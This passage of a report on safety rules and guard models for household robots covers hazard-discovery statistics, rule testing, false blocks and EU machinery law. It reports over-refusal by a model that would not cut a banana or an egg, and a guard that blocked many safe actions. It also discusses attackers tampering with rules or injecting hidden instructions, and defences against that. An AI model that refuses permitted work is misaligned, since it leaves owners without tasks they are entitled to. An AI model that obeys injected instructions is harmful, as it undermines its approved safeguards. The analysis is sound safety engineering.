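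Here it is 60 / 200, or 30%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 200 hazards at random and treating it as the next find. It would look new if none of the other 199 were in its class, which is true of 60 of the 200 hazards.

The estimate applies to the next batch of finds, and the share should fall as the search continues. It doesn't measure how many classes remain. The missing 30% could be ten fairly common hazard classes or a thousand very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the hazards. If "toy on burner" and "towel on burner" count as separate classes, more hazards will be alone in their class and the estimate will rise.

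The formula also assumes that each find is an independent draw from the same source. Many finders break this assumption. A finder that keeps rewording its last successful attack will produce clusters of near-copies, which make the search look more complete than it is. If a finder changes its method halfway through, its finds come from two sources, and the early ones may be of little use in predicting what the new method will find.

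Even a well-behaved finder's results apply only to the hazards it produces, which may differ from those a robot will meet. An image generator may often put a chainsaw on the dining table, while a household robot may work around dusty plates and trailing cables for years without seeing one. The share of a robot's real hazards that belong to new classes could therefore be far above or below 30%. To estimate that share directly, a developer would need a sample of dangerous situations from real homes.

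A finder can also be unable to recognize some hazards, and the Good–Turing estimate doesn't cover those. If the model that judges the finder's cases always rates throwing away a wallet as safe, that class of hazard will be missing from the 200 finds and from every later batch, yet the estimate could still fall to zero.

Within these limits, the estimate helps to correct an overly optimistic test result. Suppose a guard catches 95% of hazards in known classes and 42% in new ones, both invented figures. If 30% of the finder's next hazards are in new classes, the guard's overall recall on them will be:

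`0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 42% = 66.5% + 12.6% = 79.1%`

So a guard with an advertised recall of 95% would catch about 79% of the next batch of hazards. Of every 100 hazards, it would miss about 21, including 17 in new classes. Raising its recall on new classes from 42% to 60% would prevent more than five of these misses, compared with fewer than three from raising its recall on known classes from 95% to 99%.

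Overall recall is sensitive to the share of hazards that belong to new classes. If new classes made up 10% of the hazards in a home, overall recall would be about 90%, and at 50% it would be below 69%. A developer who doesn't know the share for real homes should give a range instead of a single figure.

### Can common sense cover the rest?

The main argument for broad rules is that developers don't need to list every hazard, because a modern model can fill in the details. A babysitter told to keep the children safe doesn't need a list of every object in the house. Similarly, a model that understands stoves, fabric and fire could apply "avoid harm" to a tea towel near a stove.

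In a video call, Sermanet and colleagues demonstrated that a general rule can cover a specific hazard without a developer having to find it first. A user asked their model about using the tool on the left on whatever was on the chopping board. When the tool was a knife and the board held a banana, the model found no violation. When the board held a hand, it objected and advised removing the hand. It cited the rule "I should avoid harming living things", which mentions neither knives nor hands.

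In the same demonstration, the model refused to allow an egg to be cut because it classed the egg as a living thing, and refused to allow a banana to be cut because it classed bananas as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree, but they accept that the banana refusal shows a lack of common sense. A broad rule that catches a serious danger can therefore still give unpredictable results for safe actions that resemble dangerous ones.

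The more serious objection is that telling a model to avoid harm makes no difference when it doesn't recognise something as harmful. *HazardArena* provides a good test of this because the prompt for its VLM judge was close to an "avoid harm" rule. The judge was told to "decide if executing the next step could cause harm", with no list of particular hazards.

| Hazard category | Recall | False-block rate |
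|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge caught every fire hazard without a patch, so the soft toy might not have needed one, but the judge also blocked a third of the safe actions in the fire category. It caught none of the property hazards. The benchmark has only five property scenarios, so the true recall may not be exactly zero, but reporting only the 77% average across categories would have hidden this failure.

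The judge probably misses property hazards because it doesn't count the loss of someone's belongings as harm, not because it misperceives the scene. When the task was to throw away valuables, it seems to have understood what would happen, but it treated the act as harmless and gave it a risk score of 0.10 out of 1. A specific rule such as "never throw away wallets or jewellery" could correct this, because the judge would only have to recognise that the robot is throwing away one of these items, which it can probably do. Training on refusal examples can also help. On the physical arm, it cut the share of runs in which the robot discarded valuables from 41% to zero.

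Other gaps are harder to fix by adding a rule. If a model can't detect that a burner is on or identify which bottle holds the bleach, it will fail to apply even a very specific rule. Better sensors or training on where to look would help more.

Broad rules may leave fewer of these gaps as models improve. The judge was a mid-sized model, and a stronger one might have recognised the loss of a wallet as harm. But a developer can't tell from a better average score where the remaining gaps are. If the finder, the rule-writer and the guard all use the same model, they may also miss the same hazards, and every test would then seem to confirm that "avoid harm" was enough.

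This suggests a way to decide how specific a patch should be. Before writing a rule, the developer can test the guard on the found hazard and several variations, with only "avoid harm" in its prompt. If the guard blocks them all, a new rule will add little. If it misses them, the model's common sense doesn't cover that class of hazard, and the developer has a reason to write a specific rule or collect training examples. People, or a model from a different family, should judge the cases, because the guard can't be relied on to identify its own gaps.

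## What can a new rule break, and how should it be tested before release?

If a guard model prompted only to "avoid harm" misses a hazard, the developer has a good reason to add a specific rule. But the robot will also apply that rule to thousands of actions that have nothing to do with the hazard. The rule may block some of them or contradict an older rule, and it makes the list a little harder to check.

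### The banana and the egg

Sermanet and colleagues ran into this problem in the video-call tests described in the previous section, where Gemini acted as a "Constitution Officer". In one test, it gave cutting a banana a violation score of 0%, which estimates how likely the instruction was to break the constitution. In another, it flagged cutting a banana under rule 35 because it classed the banana as fragile.

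A reviewer who reads a rule about fragile items will probably think of glasses and vases, and could easily approve rule 35 without imagining its effect on fruit. The two opposite verdicts also show that one successful test isn't enough, since a developer who had tried only the first banana would have concluded that the rule was fine.

The refusal to cut an egg is harder to fix. The model cited rule 29, with a violation score of 92%. The same rule, which concerns living things, had protected a person's hand from the knife. Deleting it would let the robot cook eggs but remove that protection. The developer could add an exception for food but would need to test it, because it could also cover a live lobster. Because people disagree about eating animal products, Sermanet and colleagues suggest that each group of users amend the rules to fit its own values.

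### Rules that conflict or converge

In Asimov's "Runaround", a robot gets stuck between two laws even though the laws are ranked. The robot, Speedy, has been ordered to fetch fuel from a pool that is dangerous to it. It moves forward to obey the order and back to protect itself, so it runs in circles. It stops only when a human deliberately walks into danger and the First Law, which requires it to protect humans, outweighs the other two.

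The 64-rule constitution that Sermanet and colleagues generated from images contains a similar conflict. One rule requires the robot to activate emergency systems without hesitation if a situation becomes unsafe, and another requires it to obtain consent before any action. Suppose the soft toy is already smouldering on the burner and the owner is in the garden. Sounding the alarm at once would break the consent rule, and waiting for the owner would break the emergency rule. Ranking the rules might not help, because the checking prompt's only question is whether an instruction violates the constitution, and a model that answered it literally would reject both options.

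Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting and resolving conflicts between rules to future work. A list of 128 rules has 8,128 pairs to check, and the next rule would add another 128. A language model could compare them quickly, but it might miss conflicts that appear only in specific situations, such as the one between the rules about consent and emergencies during a fire.

A new rule can also stop the robot from removing the hazard the rule was meant to prevent. "Never hold anything flammable near a lit burner" would stop the robot from putting a toy on the stove, but it would also stop the robot from taking the toy off if a child had put it there. Tests for a new rule should therefore include scenes in which the accident has already started.

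Amending rules creates a different problem, because their wording becomes more general and more alike. The Constitution Officer cites a rule for each violation it flags, which is how the banana error could be traced to rule 35. If a dozen rules all required the robot to weigh possible harms, the citation would be much less useful, and deleting the cited rule might not change the verdict because the other eleven would still support it.

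### The cost of a long constitution

The highest-scoring constitution in the ASIMOV tests has 128 rules and 297,982 characters. Ten rounds of amendment expanded the same rules from 12,520 characters, making them about 24 times longer. At six characters per word, including spaces, the constitution is now about 50,000 words long. A person reading 240 words a minute would need almost three and a half hours to read it, without stopping to look for conflicts.

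Sermanet and colleagues say that the constitution is very long for people to read and analyse, and that including it in every prompt causes a high delay. Language models read text in tokens, which average roughly four characters in English, so the constitution would use about 75,000 tokens. According to Google DeepMind's model card, Gemini Robotics ER 2 can take in up to 128,000 tokens at once. The rules would fill more than half of that, leaving less room for camera images and the history of the task.

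A much shorter constitution scored nearly as well as the longest one, averaging 82.3% compared with 84.3%. It has 32 rules derived from science fiction and was amended twice. At 12,545 characters, it is about 1/24 the length of the longest constitution, and a person could read it in about nine minutes. Sermanet and colleagues call it a better trade-off.

### How false blocks add up

The first section of this report showed that false alarms can outnumber real ones when unsafe actions are uncommon. The problem gets worse as the robot gets safer. Suppose that one instruction in 1,000 is unsafe, and that a filter has 95% recall and a 5% false-block rate. This is what happens to 100,000 instructions:

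| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions received | 100 | 99,900 |
| Instructions blocked | 95 | 4,995 |

The filter blocks 5,090 instructions, and 4,995 of those blocks (98%) are mistakes. An owner who gave the robot 200 instructions a day would see about ten false blocks a day and one correct block about every five days.

Better recall would hardly help, because even if the filter caught every unsafe instruction, 98% of its blocks would still be wrong. To make half of them right, the developer would have to cut the false-block rate to about 0.1%. HomeGuard, one of the better guards described earlier, wrongly blocked 13.1% of the safe cases in its own test. Those cases were deliberately similar to dangerous ones, so its rate on ordinary housework should be lower, but reaching 0.1% would take a more than hundredfold reduction. AutoRT could skip some safe tasks without much harm, but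 an owner usually wants a particular task done.

The second calculation concerns the number of rules. Suppose that a robot has 100 rules, each of which wrongly blocks only 0.1% of safe actions, and that their mistakes are independent. A safe action gets through only if all 100 rules allow it:

`combined false-block rate = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 = 9.5%`

The combined rate depends on how much the rules' mistakes overlap. It would range from 0.1%, if all the rules wrongly blocked the same actions, to 10%, if no two rules wrongly blocked the same action.

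The formula suits a checker like RoboGuard, which turns each rule into separate formulas and requires a plan to satisfy all of them. It suits a model that reads the whole constitution and gives one verdict less well. One ASIMOV constitution with 704 rules scored 85.1% in normal mode, about the same as the 85.6% for 128 merged rules. If each of the 704 rules had independently blocked 0.1% of safe actions, the model would have rejected about half of all safe actions, and such a high score would have been very hard to reach. These figures measure only accuracy, so there could still have been a smaller rise in false blocks.

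Testing the whole list of rules together, with a limit on its combined false-block rate, is more practical than testing each rule alone, which can miss rare false blocks that add up across the list. If a new rule wrongly blocks 0.1% of safe actions, a test on 100 safe actions has a 90% chance of showing no false blocks. It takes about 3,000 safe actions with no false blocks to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. To keep the combined rate of 100 independent rules at 1%, each rule could wrongly block only about one safe action in 10,000, and confirming that would take about 30,000 tests per rule.

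### A release procedure

The procedure below combines advice from robotics research with ordinary software practice. Steps marked "Inferred" are based on the problems described in this report, not on a published recommendation for robot rules.

| Step | In the soft-toy case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the hazard | Run the original scene many times and count how often the toy ends up on the burner | Inferred |
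| 2. Write the narrowest rule that covers the hazard class | "Never put anything flammable on a hot burner, except food or cooking oil in a pan" | Inferred |
| 3. Rerun old hazards and safe tasks | Test the whole rule list, including tea towels, fried eggs and a toy that is already on the burner | Partly sourced: Sermanet and colleagues compare scores before and after amendments, and *AutoSpec* scores each edit on safe and unsafe recordings |
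| 4. Have a person approve the change | Show the reviewer the rule and every verdict it changed | Sourced for reviewing the text; inferred for the verdicts |
| 5. Record the version | Save the rules, the hazard record, the test results and the name of the model that applies the rules | Inferred |
| 6. Allow reversal | Keep the previous version ready to reinstall | Inferred |

The first step matters because a model may not repeat a mistake on every run. Suppose the robot put the toy on the burner in 10% of runs before the patch. Ten clean runs afterwards would be weak evidence that the patch worked, because there was a 35% chance of getting them without it. The chance of getting 29 clean runs without the patch is below 5%.

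In the second step, the exception for food and oil lets the robot fry an egg. It could also be a loophole, since a pan of oil left on a high flame can catch fire. That hazard has a different cause, so it should have its own record and rule.

In the third step, the developer should compare verdicts case by case. Suppose the old rules wrongly blocked 30 of 1,000 safe tasks and the new ones block 32. The totals differ by only two, but the new rules might have freed 10 tasks and blocked 12 others, one of which could be turning off the stove. The safe tasks should include the lookalikes from the previous section and ordinary tasks from the robot's logs. Amendments need the same tests as new rules, because amending Asimov's Three Laws made their score worse. If a serious hazard that an earlier patch fixed comes back, the developer should hold the release even if the average has improved.

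The record should include the model's name because the same text can affect different models differently. If the developer replaces the model, the whole list needs testing again, even if the list hasn't changed.

Reinstalling the old rules stops the new false blocks but also brings back the original hazard. A developer who withdraws the burner rule should therefore replace it with a temporary restriction, such as a ban on unsupervised tasks at the stove, until a better rule is ready.

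### Human review and a protected checker

Sermanet and colleagues argue that people should have the final say over a constitution and that each site should edit it to suit its own work. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever people are around, while a hospital may need robots that work close to people. The researchers therefore expect each organisation to check the rules with the people affected, and warn against choosing a constitution just because it has the highest score.

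The case for review is good, but it weakens as the list grows, since few people will read 50,000 words carefully. Reading the rules also wouldn't have exposed the banana error. Reviewers need to see what the rules did in tests, preferably as a short list of actions that the latest change newly blocked or allowed.

An approved constitution can still fail if an attacker alters it or gets the model to ignore it. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" to prevent this. It would check both the main model's commands and its replies to the user. Its prompt would be fixed, with markers around the text being checked, so that it could ignore any instructions hidden in that text. They concede that an attacker might compromise this system too, but argue that it would be harder.

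One suggested way to detect tampering with the rules is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and regularly compare it with the official version on a trusted server. A match shows that the robot has the approved text, but not that the rules are good, so the tests are still needed.

The checker also needs reliable information. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver the "cake" on its back to someone, when the cake is actually a bomb. No constitution can help if the checker has only the text of the command. The same problem arises in the soft toy example if the camera feed is false or if the checker's only description of the burner comes from the main model.

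### Certified safety functions

Industrial robots already have safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, that engineers verify before use. Engineers also rate how reliably each function must work. One common rating, performance level d (PL d) in the standard ISO 13849-1, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

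At 200 instructions a day, the filter in the first calculation would miss an unsafe instruction about once every 100 days. This rate isn't directly comparable to the PL d figure, which covers faults that disable a safety function, whereas the filter's misses are misclassifications by software that is working normally. The difference is still large enough to show why nobody should rely on such a filter in place of an emergency stop.

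In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. The previous edition generally required safety functions to meet performance level (PL) d. According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 now lists the functions individually with a default level for each, and designers can use a detailed risk assessment instead of the default. The new edition also treats changes to settings as a safety matter. Both parts have a clause on setting the parameters of safety functions, and Part 2 adds one on verifying and validating those settings (ISO, 2025).

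An engineer can change a numeric parameter such as maximum speed, run the robot and measure the result. A rule such as "never put anything flammable on a hot burner" can't be measured the same way, because its effect depends on how a model interprets each scene. Tests on thousands of scenes can estimate how often the rule works, but the model may still misread the next scene.

The standard also relies on engineers knowing what the robot will handle. Part 2 applies to the whole application, including the workpieces and the task program. According to its introduction, handling a hot metal bolt carries a different risk from handling a box of paper tissues. An integrator can assess the bolt before a factory robot picks it up, but a household robot may meet a new object with every request. Household robots are also outside the standard, since ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* excludes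 consumer products and service robots in places open to the public.

Google DeepMind cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is not safety-rated, and the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 rules out safety-critical uses. These include work in any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Unsupervised cooking very likely falls under this exclusion.

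For now, a patch to a constitution or guard model should be added on top of the certified functions. It can make the robot refuse more actions, but it should not be able to raise a force limit or disable an emergency stop. The certified functions can't replace the patch, because they don't detect semantic hazards.

### Changing safety functions under EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, confirms that manufacturers will have no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two.

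The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that the regulation requires a third party to assess. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the manufacturer must also design self-evolving machinery to stay within defined limits however its behaviour develops.

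The regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving" (Cristal Standards, 2025). The law firm Gowling WLG reads the term broadly and expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need third-party certification. A narrower reading would exclude a model whose weights stay fixed after training. A safety memory like RoboSafe's, which adds entries while the robot works, seems to be self-evolving on either reading. A guard model that changes only when the developer retrains it would be covered on the broad reading but perhaps not on the narrow one.

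These provisions matter only if the guard performs a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, explains that an AI system performs one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance. This explanation was written for the AI Act, so it may not settle every question under the Machinery Regulation. By its wording, though, a guard sold to prevent kitchen fires would qualify, while a planner sold as a household assistant might not, even if both had the same burner rule in their prompts.

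The 2026 amendments also took machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the European Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves a gap, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations on matters such as data governance, bias and cybersecurity. This seems right about data governance and bias but overstated on cybersecurity, because the regulation already requires manufacturers to identify and protect software and data critical to compliance, and to design machinery so that a cyberattack doesn't create a hazard, according to Gowling WLG. If a robot's compliance depended on its constitution,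 the rule file would presumably need this protection, and the hash check could be part of it.

The law also affects who may change the rules. A notice from Cyprus's labour inspectorate, reported in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, says that anyone who substantially modifies a machine, by changing its use or how dangerous it is, counts as its manufacturer. That person must then repeat the safety documentation and the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. (The notice gives 14 January as the regulation's starting date, but the German guide and Gowling WLG both give 20 January.)

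This could complicate the advice that each site should edit its own constitution. A hospital that deleted a rule about keeping away from people might make the robot more dangerous and so take on the manufacturer's duties. Adding a restriction seems less likely to do that, but a badly worded one could stop the robot from turning off a stove. A manufacturer could reduce the uncertainty by saying which rules customers may edit and testing the permitted variations before sale.
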